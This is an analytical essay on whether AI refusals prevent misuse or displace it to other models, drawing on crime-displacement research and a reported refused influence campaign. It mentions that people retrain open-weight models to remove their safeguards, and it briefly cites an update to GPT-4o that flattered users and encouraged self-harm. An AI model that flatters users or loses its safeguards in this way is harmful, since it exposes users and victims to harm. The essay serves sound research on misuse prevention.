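# Do AI refusals prevent misuse or displace it to other sources?

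## What a refusal does and what displacement means

An AI model refuses when it declines to give some or all of the help a user asked for. Developers train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refuse requests that would assist fraud, hacking, harassment or the building of weapons. Whether a refusal prevents any harm depends on what the user does next, since another model, a website or an accomplice may offer the same help. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked crime shifts in this way. They have debated its extent since the 1970s, mostly for burglary, car theft and robbery, and much of their findings applies to people who misuse AI.

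### A refused request

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The plan had six parts, including posting hostile comments on social media, emailing Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents, and accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

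The user could now drop the campaign, keep trying with ChatGPT, or go elsewhere: to another company's model, to a model running on the operators' own computers, or back to writing everything by hand.

At the end of the month the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the operation, which was apparently under way by then. The report followed five of the draft's six parts, omitting the one about Inner Mongolia, and mentioned a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts did not appear to have been generated by ChatGPT. OpenAI's description of the wider programme mentions DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download, running on local machines. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that this campaign, too, probably used locally hosted Chinese models.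 OpenAI banned the user's account.

The campaign failed. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and by the user's own estimate the platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. We can't tell whether the refusal contributed to this, because there is no version of the campaign with ChatGPT's help to compare it with. Looking across the scams and influence operations in the same report, OpenAI concludes that a post's reach probably depended more on the popularity of the account that posted it than on the use of AI-generated content.

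### Two simple answers

A developer that counts refusals as harm prevented assumes that everyone it refuses gives up or finds nothing useful elsewhere. The Takaichi case shows that some people carry on. The opposite answer, "they will get it anyway", assumes that the person wants the result badly enough to look elsewhere, however much trouble it takes, and that the help they find is as good as the help the model withheld.

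Police who fit window locks or install cameras hear the objection that they only move crime around, according to *Step 12*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for crime analysts. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), the criminologists Clarke and Weisburd traced this objection to a bias in older theories, which explained crime by the offender's disposition and treated circumstances as secondary. On that view, offenders' motives determine how much crime there is, and locks only move it. The rival routine activity theory holds that the amount of crime depends just as much on how many suitable targets there are and who guards them, so fewer opportunities mean fewer crimes. The rational choice perspective falls between the two. It holds that offenders will switch to another crime if it offers roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate rise in risk or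 effort, but otherwise they may not.

Many people don't look elsewhere when they are blocked. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives two examples of this. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, and a hotel guest who occasionally steals an alarm clock is unlikely to seek out hotels that don't secure theirs. An addict or a career criminal has more reason to keep looking. Similarly, a bored teenager and a police unit with hundreds of staff might type the same request into a chatbot and get the same refusal, but they are unlikely to respond to it in the same way.

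Few criminologists seem to have defended the strong claim that displacement is inevitable. In *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Barnes looked for advocates of this claim in the literature of his time and found that supporters of crime prevention were stating it themselves to refute it.

### How a closed model withholds help, and why an open one cannot

ChatGPT is a closed model, meaning users can reach it only through a service run by its developer or a partner, who can monitor and block requests. A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use of a model harder, and a closed model usually has several.

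Refusals mostly come from training. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them, and this changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes this separately from detection, which is done by filters, separate programs that read what goes into the model or what comes out. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys controls of this kind, reports that classifiers on Anthropic's servers can intervene while an answer is streaming to the user. Google's cloud customers can adjust how strictly its filters block hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. When Google hosts Claude, it also runs its own filter for images of child sexual abuse, separate from Anthropic's. So what looks to the user like a model refusing may be a filter blocking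 the exchange, and the same model can be stricter on one service than on another.

Filters can steer an answer as well as block it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, if a classifier suggests that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops Claude from answering at all. Developers also ban accounts, which cuts users off from harmless help as well as harmful help. Each of these measures lets some misuse through, so developers combine them, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as defence in depth.

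An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that none of the safeguards on closed models gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. Filters run outside the model, so a user with a private copy can leave them out. The developer cannot see that user's requests and has no account to ban. Refusals are trained into the weights, so an unaltered download may still refuse, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

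The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

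Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but one person's altered copy can serve everyone who downloads it. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model over ten times more resistant to later training in hazardous biological capabilities than models with safeguards added after the main training.

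### The types of displacement

Thomas Reppetto brought the term "displacement" into criminology in 1976 but, as Barnes notes, never fully defined it. *Displacement*, Hesseling's review of 55 studies from the early 1990s, uses Thomas Gabor's later definition of it as "a change in offender behavior, along illegitimate means", made to get round a preventive measure or other unfavourable conditions. Reppetto listed five forms, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990, in which one offender takes another's place. Most of the crime examples below are from Hesseling's review, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

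| What changes | In crime | After a refusal or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Thieves move from London Underground stations with cameras to stations without them | The user takes the request to another company's model |
| Time | A campaign in Plymouth urges drivers to lock their cars, and some car crime shifts to the early morning | The user waits for a later model that will help |
| Target | New British cars must have steering locks, so thieves take older cars | The user gives up on faking a picture of a president and fakes one of a local councillor |
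| Tactic | London post offices put up screens, and robbers threaten staff with guns through them | The user writes the scam messages by hand, or pays someone to do it |
| Offence | A credit-card fraudster turns to forging cheques | The user abandons malware and tries a romance scam |
| Offender | Police arrest a drug dealer and another takes over the corner | A new gang picks up the business of one that a developer has banned |

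The steering locks are a warning to anyone who measures success at the point of protection. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, new cars made up 20.9 percent of stolen cars in Britain in 1969 and 5.1 percent in 1973, while the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant. A manufacturer that looked only at its new cars would have called the locks a triumph. An AI developer that looks only at its own model is in much the same position. (The Center treats this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement cancelled most of the gain, at least in the short run.)

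The analogy is inexact. Switching from ChatGPT to an equally able chatbot is like walking to the next street. Switching to a downloaded model changes the offender's tactics as well as the place, because it requires hardware, some know-how and patience with worse answers. Hesseling criticises most researchers for ignoring such combinations, although a burglar can change neighbourhood, hour and tools at once. Asking the same model in a different way changes only the tactic.

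A bigger difference is that the model is usually a tool for the crime rather than its target. Refusing is therefore closer to what Hesseling calls the control of facilitators, the things someone needs to commit a particular crime. His example is the motorcycle helmet. Where the law requires one, a thief riding without a helmet is more likely to be arrested. So when a refused request reappears at another model, the request has been displaced, but the harm has been displaced only if the fraud or the smear then goes ahead.

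Whether misuse counts as displaced also depends on how long one waits before deciding. In a 1984 study of burglars, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. By that rule, an operator who spent a week setting up DeepSeek would not count. Barnes, at the other extreme, includes changes between generations of criminals, which he calls generational displacement. Alarms and better safes made bank burglary so hard that young criminals never consider it, and some of them rob convenience stores instead. The AI counterpart would be a newcomer who has heard that the big chatbots refuse, never tries them, and starts with an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model altered so that it seldom refuses. Refusals would have influenced that choice even though no developer's records would show one.

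The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* excludes the sixth type because displacement means a change that offenders make so that they can keep offending, and here the original offender has stopped. That distinction offers the victim little comfort. It can also be hard to tell whether a new offender has replaced the original one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and were refused. OpenAI had already banned the user behind the Takaichi plan, who had described attacks on the same man. The new accounts could be replacements for that user, or part of an effort that had been running at the same time.

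### Giving up, and benefits that spread

Someone who drops the harmful act after a refusal desists. Criminologists often use the word for the end of a whole criminal career, but that is a lot to expect from a refusal. Here it means dropping a single act, and the same person may try something else later.

Blocking an opportunity for crime can also reduce crime in places that nobody protected. Clarke and Weisburd proposed the term diffusion of benefits for this reverse of displacement. Their clearest case is a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummies on three others, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Children knew that cameras had caught some vandals, but not which buses had them. Clarke and Weisburd call this deterrence, in which offenders overestimate the risk of getting caught. They distinguish it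 from discouragement, in which offenders come to think that the crime is no longer worth the effort. After the London post offices put up their screens, robberies of staff and customers whom the screens did not protect also fell, apparently because word had got round that security was better.

The two effects are easy to confuse in the data. Hesseling cites a 1980 study that found cameras at some London Underground stations displaced some theft and robbery to nearby stations. Clarke and Weisburd cite a 1979 study of cameras on the same network in which crime fell at nearby stations too. The earlier researchers had attributed that fall to coincidence.

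Refusals could plausibly spread benefits to other AI systems through both deterrence and discouragement. A fraudster who loses one account may suspect that every AI company is watching, and a would-be hacker who gets two refusals may conclude that chatbots are useless for hacking. Deterrence should be weaker with open-weight models, because someone who runs a model at home can be fairly sure that no company is monitoring them. They could still be discouraged if the model is bad enough or too much trouble to set up.

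### Better and worse displacement

Even complete displacement may leave people better off. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the new pattern of crime does less harm than the old one, and malign when it does more. Displacement is benign, for example, when a robber turns to petty theft. *Defining Displacement* also counts a project as benign if it prevents 100 crimes in one area and causes 50 in another. Malign displacement includes a shift to more serious offences or to more vulnerable victims. The post office robbers are hard to classify because more of their attempts failed, but more of them pointed guns.

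Moving to another model can have equally mixed effects. The move is benign if the new model is weaker and produces a clumsier scam that fewer people fall for, but it may not be if the model also answers the user's next ten requests, including some the user would never have put to ChatGPT. The first developer also can no longer see what the user is doing. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign's launch because the user, who had run the campaign without ChatGPT, came back to have the paperwork edited.

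## How a refused person chooses to stop, persist or go elsewhere

Criminologists who work on crime prevention mostly treat a blocked offender's next move as a choice, and they have some idea of what influences it.

### Effort, risk and reward

The idea that offenders choose comes partly from British government research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), the researchers found that whether a youth ran away from a probation hostel or training school, or reoffended while living there, seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that changing the circumstances might also reduce ordinary crime outside these institutions.

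The rational choice perspective that grew out of this work assumes that people commit crimes to get commonplace things such as money, status, sex and excitement. They weigh the reward against the effort and risk, often crudely and in a hurry, and know only some of their options. If something blocks their first choice and no alternative looks worth the effort and risk, they may settle for a smaller reward, offend less often, or find a legal way to get what they wanted.

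An offender's choice depends on how they perceive the alternative. Someone who has never heard of a free uncensored model can't turn to it, and someone who wrongly believes that the police watch every download may avoid it. Offenders may also have moral objections to an alternative. Clarke's example is that almost anyone might steal something small from work, but hardly anyone would mug an old lady. Similarly, someone who would ask a familiar chatbot for a nasty message might be unwilling to join a criminal forum to get one.

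Clarke also separates the decision to take up a kind of crime, which people reach over a long period, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which is often much quicker. A refusal interrupts a particular offence, but it doesn't undo a fraudster's earlier decision to take up fraud.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.) A developer can use its "uplift model" to estimate whether safeguards are enough trouble to put people off. The developer estimates how much time a novice would need to cause a given kind of harm, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then tests the safeguards to measure how much time they add. Suppose half of would-be attackers would spend ten hours on a plan but only a tenth would spend a hundred. Safeguards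 that raised the time needed from ten hours to a hundred would put off four-fifths of those who would otherwise have gone ahead.

Making safeguards slow to bypass works only if attackers have no quicker route to equally good help. An attacker who can get that help elsewhere in five hours has no reason to spend ninety hours getting past the safeguards, so the easiest good substitute limits how much trouble a safeguard can cause anyone who knows about that substitute.

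### Which alternatives are close enough

Cornish and Clarke (1987) developed the concept of "choice-structuring properties" in *Understanding Crime Displacement* to work out which crimes offenders might turn to next. These properties are the features of a crime that make it suit some offenders and not others, such as what it pays, how much skill and nerve it takes, and how likely it is to end in arrest. On this account, an offender who can no longer commit a favourite crime will look for one with similar properties.

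Which car a thief steals can depend on what the thief wants it for. In the United States in the mid-1980s, thieves who stripped cars for parts favoured European models with good audio equipment, joyriders took American muscle cars, and thieves who wanted a car to resell mostly took expensive luxury models. If manufacturers made some muscle cars harder to steal, Clarke would look for displaced joyriding only among the other muscle cars.

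West Germany provided a larger test of the idea when it began fining people who rode motorcycles without a helmet. Many of the thieves this deterred had presumably wanted a joyride or a lift home late at night, so the researchers checked whether they stole cars or bicycles instead. Between 1980 and 1986, motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand, and bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they began. Clarke suggests that a bicycle is impractical for a long trip home, while a car is harder to steal and may not offer the same thrills.

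A chatbot's help also has choice-structuring properties. It is quick, cheap and fluently written, and it doesn't require trusting an accomplice. Which of these properties matter depends on the task. Someone who wants fake reviews in a foreign language needs fluency, which many models can supply. Someone stuck halfway through breaking into a network needs help with that network, and a general web page about hacking is a poor replacement.

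### Does the motive have to find an outlet?

The rival view is that offenders' motives determine how much crime there is. Its strongest form is what Barnes calls "hydraulic" theories, in which something close to compulsion drives offenders, so when they lose one opportunity they find another. The missing motorcycle thefts are hard to reconcile with these theories.

Interviews with burglars give the view more support. Bennett and Wright, whose study Hesseling reviews, asked 128 imprisoned burglars what they did when they couldn't complete a burglary. Nearly half said this had never happened to them. Of the rest, 43 percent said they burgled somewhere else, 41 percent said they gave up, at least for the time being, and the others said it depended. Dutch burglars were more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72 percent said they then chose another. When asked what they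 would do if they couldn't complete a burglary, only 4 percent said they would stop offending altogether.

These figures probably overstate how determined most offenders are. Barnes points out that such samples lean towards older and more experienced criminals, and that answers to hypothetical questions may not match what people do. Samples of prisoners also probably include too few people who give up easily, since they are less likely to end up in prison.

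Even drug addicts, who should be the best example of people with a fixed need, respond in different ways when a crime is thwarted. A study of 30 active burglars who were addicts found many instances in which a neighbour, a dog or an alarm had put one of them off. Sometimes the burglar found another house, but just as often he borrowed money, shoplifted, or sold something he had obtained honestly. Another study, of 62 addicts in the Dutch city of Groningen, sorted them into seven types and concluded that about half of them belonged to types inclined to displace their crimes.

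Two police campaigns against street prostitution in London suggest that commitment affects whether people stop or go elsewhere. In Finsbury Park, many of the women had only a marginal commitment to the trade, with some travelling in by train for the day, and most gave it up or went home. In another part of the city, the women were more committed, and after a similar campaign they moved to other streets and, to some extent, other hours.

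One worry about the rational choice account is that it can explain any outcome after the fact, because anything offenders do can be taken as proof of what was worth it to them. The account is useful only if researchers first name the alternatives that should attract a given group and then check whether the group moved to them. The helmet researchers did roughly that, and a wave of car thefts could have proved them wrong.

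In *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, Hayward (2007) accepts that the approach is useful against theft and other crimes committed for gain, but argues that it offers limited protection against "expressive" crimes, which people commit for the feeling rather than the proceeds. Some expressive crimes do respond to circumstances, though. After a New Jersey phone company let customers see or trace a caller's number in the late 1980s, complaints about nuisance calls fell by at least a quarter within a year in the areas with the service. There was no sign that obscene callers had switched to areas without it. Clarke thinks many of them were targeting women they knew, so calling a stranger in another town would have been no substitute.

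Chat logs give some evidence of whether ordinary users stop or persist after a refusal. Model output is partly random, so a model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. He took conversations with 15 models in which an automatic moderation tool had found some risk in the user's first message, and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Thirteen combinations of model and chat log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect, though the best estimate for one was an increase, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request.

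This evidence shows whether users left a conversation, not whether they gave up. Users who left may have lost interest or opened another chatbot, and those who stayed may have been rephrasing the request or asking about something unrelated. Many of the flagged messages may also have been harmless.

### Motive, familiarity and opportunity

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether an offender is likely to move depends on motive, familiarity with the alternatives, and how near the next opportunity is. Both the strength and the kind of motive matter. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to learn a new skill or search for a new target. People who offend for money tend to look for something that pays about as well, while those acting on emotion are less likely to carry on elsewhere once their situation has changed.

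Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, because anything else takes more effort and carries more risk. The less familiar an alternative is, the less likely they are to take it up, a pattern the criminologist John Eck called familiarity decay. In studies of places, this usually means that displacement is most likely near the original crime and becomes rarer with distance. Highly motivated offenders may go further, but they have to spend time scouting or learning first, and there is less crime in the meantime.

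How easily a refused AI user can switch to another source depends mostly on what they would have to learn. A second chatbot with the same kind of text box requires little learning. A model that they must download, install and perhaps alter requires more, unless a friend sends them a working copy with instructions. Most offenders learn their skills from peers and from practice, so an obscure method may become familiar within a year.

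Offenders usually respond to a preventive measure by making the easiest change, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises anyone planning a measure to work out what that change would be and either block it or watch for it. Barnes adds that measures that require only small adjustments can backfire, because offenders learn each new method at a comfortable pace and may end up with more methods than before. He wants preventive measures to disrupt offenders' habits as much as possible, but leaves open whether to introduce the measures together or one after another.

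The history of steering locks gives Clarke some support. West Germany made them compulsory in the 1960s for every car on the road. Thefts dropped almost immediately and had stayed down when Clarke was writing three decades later. Britain required the locks only on new cars, so thieves could keep stealing older cars while they learned to defeat the locks and taught beginners. Clarke suggests this as one possible reason the locks worked better in West Germany, but allows that the German locks may simply have been better. AI refusals resemble the British case because people can keep practising on models that don't refuse.

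### Four people with a refused request

A fifteen-year-old who is furious with a teacher asks a chatbot to write a fake confession in the teacher's name. His anger may not last the evening. He is unlikely to learn to run a model on his laptop, but he may well try another chatbot if it's already on his phone. A fake confession takes little skill to write, so another source would probably serve him just as well, and the refusal's effect depends mostly on whether he stops.

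A fraudster who works for profit needs thousands of messages rather than one, so a weekend spent setting up a substitute is easier to justify, and she will probably switch. If the new model writes less convincingly, fewer victims may reply, and if her income falls far enough she may try another line of business. Hesseling cites a study of imprisoned robbers who wanted less dangerous work even if it paid less. The occasional robbers favoured fraud, and the habitual ones favoured dealing drugs.

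A skilled network intruder hardly needs to look for alternatives, because he already has his own tools, colleagues to ask, and enough knowledge to spot a weaker model's mistakes. A refusal slows him somewhat on routine work, but it hinders him much more on a task at the edge of his ability, where only the most capable models are any help. The measured effect of refusals on intruders would therefore depend on which tasks were studied.

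People planning mass violence are the least likely to give up after a refusal. Clarke warns that when the stakes are high, offenders will test new defences and sometimes find a weakness. But strong motivation doesn't give a person the ability to carry out a plan. Baggage screening virtually eliminated aircraft hijackings in the 1970s, even though hijackers were strongly motivated. Clarke concedes, however, that some terrorists may have turned to car bombs, assassinations or hostage-taking without researchers detecting the shift. A refusal may make no difference to an attack that requires only a vehicle and a crowd, but if the plan requires expertise the planner lacks, one bad answer from a substitute source may ruin it.

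Someone with a strong motive will probably look elsewhere after a refusal, but we can infer very little from that motive about how much harm they will do with what they find.

### Counting the harm prevented

A short formula keeps these two questions apart. Suppose that everyone a model refuses would have done the same amount of harm with its help. A share *b* of them get round the refusal and do all of that harm. A share *s* use a substitute and do *q* times as much, *q* being the relative harm. The rest stop and do none. The harm that remains is *b* + *s* × *q*, so the share of harm that the refusal prevents is

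1 − *b* − *s* × *q*

Doing the work by hand counts as using a substitute, usually one with a low *q*. The table assumes *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.6, so 30 percent of people stop. Its last column shows the result if the developer closed every way around the refusal and everyone who had used one switched to the substitute.

| Relative harm (*q*) | Harm still done by people who get round the refusal | Harm still done with substitutes | Harm prevented | Harm prevented with no way round |
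|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 57% | 33% | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 90% | 0% | −5% |

In the first row, the refusal prevents 60 percent of the harm even though 70 percent of people carry on. Someone who counted only people would correctly see massive displacement but would miss that the refusal succeeded. Even if everyone went to a substitute that was half as harmful, the refusal would prevent half the harm.

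When *q* is 0.95, the substitute is nearly as good as the refusing model, and 30 of the 33 points come from people who stop. When *q* is 1.5, the extra harm done with substitutes equals the harm prevented when others stop, and above 1.5 the refusal increases total harm. Values that high could occur if, for example, the substitute encouraged people to attempt something more ambitious.

The last column affects how much effort a developer should put into closing workarounds. When a person moves from a workaround to a substitute, the harm they would have done falls by a fraction 1 − *q*, which is half in the first row and a twentieth in the second. Closing workarounds reduces harm much more if it makes some of these people give up instead.

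The least realistic assumption is that each person would do equal harm. To drop it, let *h* be the harm each member of a group would have done with the model's help, and let each group have its own *b*, *s* and *q*. The share of harm prevented is then the sum of *h* × (1 − *b* − *s* × *q*) over everyone refused, divided by the sum of *h* over the same people.

The share of people who stop after a refusal can differ greatly from the share of harm prevented, because some people would do much more harm than others. Suppose a model refuses 100 people, of whom 99 would each have done one unit of harm and the last would have done 901. If the 99 give up and the last finds an equally good substitute, the refusal has stopped 99 percent of the people but prevented 9.9 percent of the harm. If the last person gives up and the 99 find equally good substitutes, it has stopped 1 percent of the people but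 prevented 90.1 percent of the harm.

An average over ordinary users is therefore weak evidence about the rare person who could do most of the damage, and who may also be the hardest to deter. Hesseling worries about the opposite problem in interviews with prisoners, whose persistence may not be typical of offenders in general. In both cases, researchers need to know how much harm the people in the sample would have done, as well as how many gave up.

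The formula also assumes that people who get round a refusal lose nothing, although some will get their answer too late or get a worse one. It treats people who stop as doing no harm, although 36 percent of the Dutch burglars said they would turn to some other crime if they couldn't complete a burglary. And it covers only people who ask, so it omits anyone who has heard that chatbots refuse and either drops the idea or goes straight to an uncensored model.

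## How displacement is measured, in crime and in AI misuse

A developer can't get most of the numbers in that formula from its own records, because people who leave a service stop appearing in them. Criminologists likewise seldom learn where deterred burglars went instead, so they usually count crimes in several places before and after a preventive measure.

### Three areas and a quotient

The usual design uses three areas. Area A gets the measure, such as extra patrols. Area B is a buffer around A, where offenders would most likely go instead. Area C is the control, a comparable area that neither the measure nor the displaced offenders reach, and it shows how crime would have changed without the measure.

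The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). They tried it out on British burglary schemes, which they also discuss in *The geographical movement of a crime*. With 0 for the count before the measure and 1 for the count after it, the formula is

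WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose burglaries in A fall from 100 to 60, burglaries in B rise from 100 to 110, and burglaries in C stay at 1,000. B/C rises by 0.01 and A/C falls by 0.04, so the WDQ is 0.01 ÷ −0.04, or −0.25. This means that a quarter of the reduction in A was displaced to the adjacent area, B, leaving a net reduction of 30 burglaries.

The control matters more than this example suggests. If burglaries in C had fallen from 1,000 to 900, A and B should also have fallen by a tenth without the measure, to 90 each. A had 30 fewer than that and B had 20 more, so the WDQ is now −0.67 and the net saving is only 10 burglaries. The net saving, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* calls the total net effect, is easier to explain to a police chief than a quotient is.

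Throughout the table, A still falls from 100 to 60 and C stays at 1,000. Only the change in B varies. The interpretations follow the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*.

| Burglaries in B afterwards (100 before) | WDQ | Reading | Net change in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | Benefits spread, and B gained more than A | −90 |
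| 80 | 0.5 | Benefits spread, but B gained less than A | −60 |
| 100 | 0 | Neither displacement nor diffusion | −40 |
| 110 | −0.25 | Some displacement | −30 |
| 140 | −1 | Displacement cancelled the gain | 0 |
| 160 | −1.5 | Displacement exceeded the gain | +20 |

The quotient shows only that burglary in B changed when burglary in A did. People who used to burgle in A may have committed the ten extra burglaries, but so may someone who lives in B and has just left prison.

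### When the treated area did not improve

The WDQ can be extreme when crime in the target area barely changes relative to the control, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Ratcliffe and Breen report an example from Camden, New Jersey, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*. In the winter of 2004–05, the city's police put extra uniformed patrols into crime hot spots for seven weeks. Violent crime rose by 7.7 percent in the patrolled area and by 6.6 percent in the rest of the city, which served as the control. In the buffer, it fell by 53.8 percent, and the WDQ was −108.5. According to the table, that would mean displacement a hundred times larger than the gain, even though violent crime in the buffer had more than halved.

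The vehicle crime figures mislead in the other direction. Vehicle crime fell by 5.3 percent in A, 2.4 percent in B and 43.6 percent in the rest of the city. Both areas got worse relative to the rest of the city, and dividing one deterioration by the other gave a WDQ of 2.3, which looks like a large diffusion of benefits. Ratcliffe and Breen interpret it that way, although they also quote Bowers and Johnson's rule that one shouldn't look for displacement or diffusion when A hasn't improved relative to the control. The rule seems right, because if A had no gain, none could have moved to B.

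Camden's drug figures show a different problem. Recorded drug offences in A rose by 81 percent during the patrols, which is unsurprising because police generally record a drug offence only when they find one. After the patrols ended, the figure was two-thirds lower than before they began. Similarly, when AI developers install a better misuse detector, recorded abuse may rise even as actual abuse falls.

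### Drawing the boundaries

If the buffer is too small, displaced crimes fall outside it and evaluators miss them. If those crimes fall in the control area (C), evaluators also overstate the gain, because the rise in C makes the target area (A) look better by comparison. If the buffer is too large, it may include places where no displaced offender would go, and the ordinary crime in those places hides the change. Ratcliffe and Breen drew Camden's buffer with the officers who patrolled the area, taking account of a river, marshes, a park and gang territories.

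A buffer can be separate from the treated area, since a drug dealer whom police drive out of one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another. It can also be a different method or type of target instead of a place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* gives the example of a town that gates the alleys behind its houses to stop burglars from breaking in at the back. The evaluators might then count burglaries through the front door, or burglaries of businesses. They need a logical reason to expect displacement to the buffer, which should be proportionate in size to the treated area and not overlap with other projects.

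Evaluators can easily mistake a buffer, the area where displaced crime would show up, for a control, and so count displacement as evidence of success. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area, rises from 100 to 110 next door, and stays at 100 further away. An evaluator who uses the area next door as the control will conclude that crime was rising and that the project prevented 35 crimes. But if the ten extra crimes came from the treated area, the project prevented only 15. The same mistake can happen with time, for instance when police crack down at weekends and the evaluator uses Mondays and Fridays as the comparison.

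### Small numbers

The WDQ doesn't include a test of statistical significance. Ratcliffe and Breen suggest testing the underlying counts first, and the burglary example shows why. If burglaries happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of around 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, and the difference between two such counts by about 14. A rise from 100 to 110 is therefore not unusual. The 95 percent interval for the true change in B runs from roughly 18 fewer burglaries to 38 more. Even if the figures for A and C were exact, the WDQ could be anywhere from about 0.46 (a substantial diffusion of benefits) to −0.96 (almost complete displacement).

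Displacement was hard to measure in Weisburd and Green's *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which studied Minneapolis after an experiment had sent extra patrols to some of the city's hot spots. They chose 20 hot spots where calls to the police had fallen significantly and looked for displacement within two blocks of each. At one hot spot, calls fell by 49, while the surrounding blocks produced 1,116 calls a year. If all 49 had moved to those blocks, calls there would have risen by about 4 percent, which is hard to tell from normal yearly variation. Nine of the 20 surrounding areas also overlapped with others. And if some offenders moved into an area while others were scared off, the two effects could cancel out.

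Weisburd and Green worry that studies like this are biased towards finding no displacement. Few evaluations were designed to look for it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* describes a review of more than 200 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. Only 102 examined displacement or diffusion, and most of those gave no way to compare the size of these effects with the gain from the measure itself.

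### What the counts miss

An offender who moves to a town outside the study, or switches to an offence that nobody counts, looks the same in the data as one who has stopped. Changing the formula can't fix this, but other methods can supply some of the missing information.

Randomisation helps show whether the measure worked. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly assigned 110 hot spots to extra patrols or normal policing, so the police couldn't favour places that were already improving. Calls about crime fell by 19 percent in the hot spots with extra patrols and 6 percent in the others. Randomising doesn't show where the missing crime went, though researchers can compare the streets around the two groups of hot spots. The Minneapolis researchers spaced their hot spots far enough apart to keep the patrols separate, but not far enough to separate displaced offenders. Leaving a clear two-block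 zone around each hot spot would have forced them to drop many of the busiest ones. Weisburd and Green therefore want separate studies of displacement, using measures already known to work.

An interrupted time series uses many counts from before and after the measure, instead of one before and one after. It can show whether crime in B began to rise when crime in A began to fall, or had already been rising for a year. It can also show whether a shift fades as offenders lose interest or grows as they learn. The method works only where crime is frequent, because weekly counts of two or three burglaries are mostly noise.

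Researchers can also ask offenders where they went. Ratcliffe and Breen cite work in Jersey City which found that people in the drug and prostitution trades tended to resist starting again elsewhere. Interviews can reveal moves that no database covers, including moves to legal work. But they depend on honest answers and on finding the people who left as well as those who stayed.

### From streets to models

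For AI misuse, A is the harm people do with the refusing model, B is the harm they do with substitutes, and C is a comparable harm for which the model's rules did not change. For example, if a developer stops its model from writing romance scams, A is the money victims lose to romance scams written with that model, and B is what they lose to those written with other models or by hand. C might be losses to fake rental listings, if the developer treats those as it did before.

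The quotient then connects directly to the share of harm prevented. Recall that *b* is the share of refused people who get round the refusal, *s* the share who use a substitute, and *q* the substitute's relative harm. If the model used to help all of them and C stays level, harm in A falls by 1 − *b* and harm in B rises by *s* × *q*. So

WDQ = −(*s* × *q*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

and the share of harm prevented is (1 − *b*) × (1 + WDQ). With figures from the earlier table (*b* 0.1, *s* 0.6 and *q* 0.5), the WDQ is −0.33 and the harm prevented is again 60 percent, or 0.9 × 0.67.

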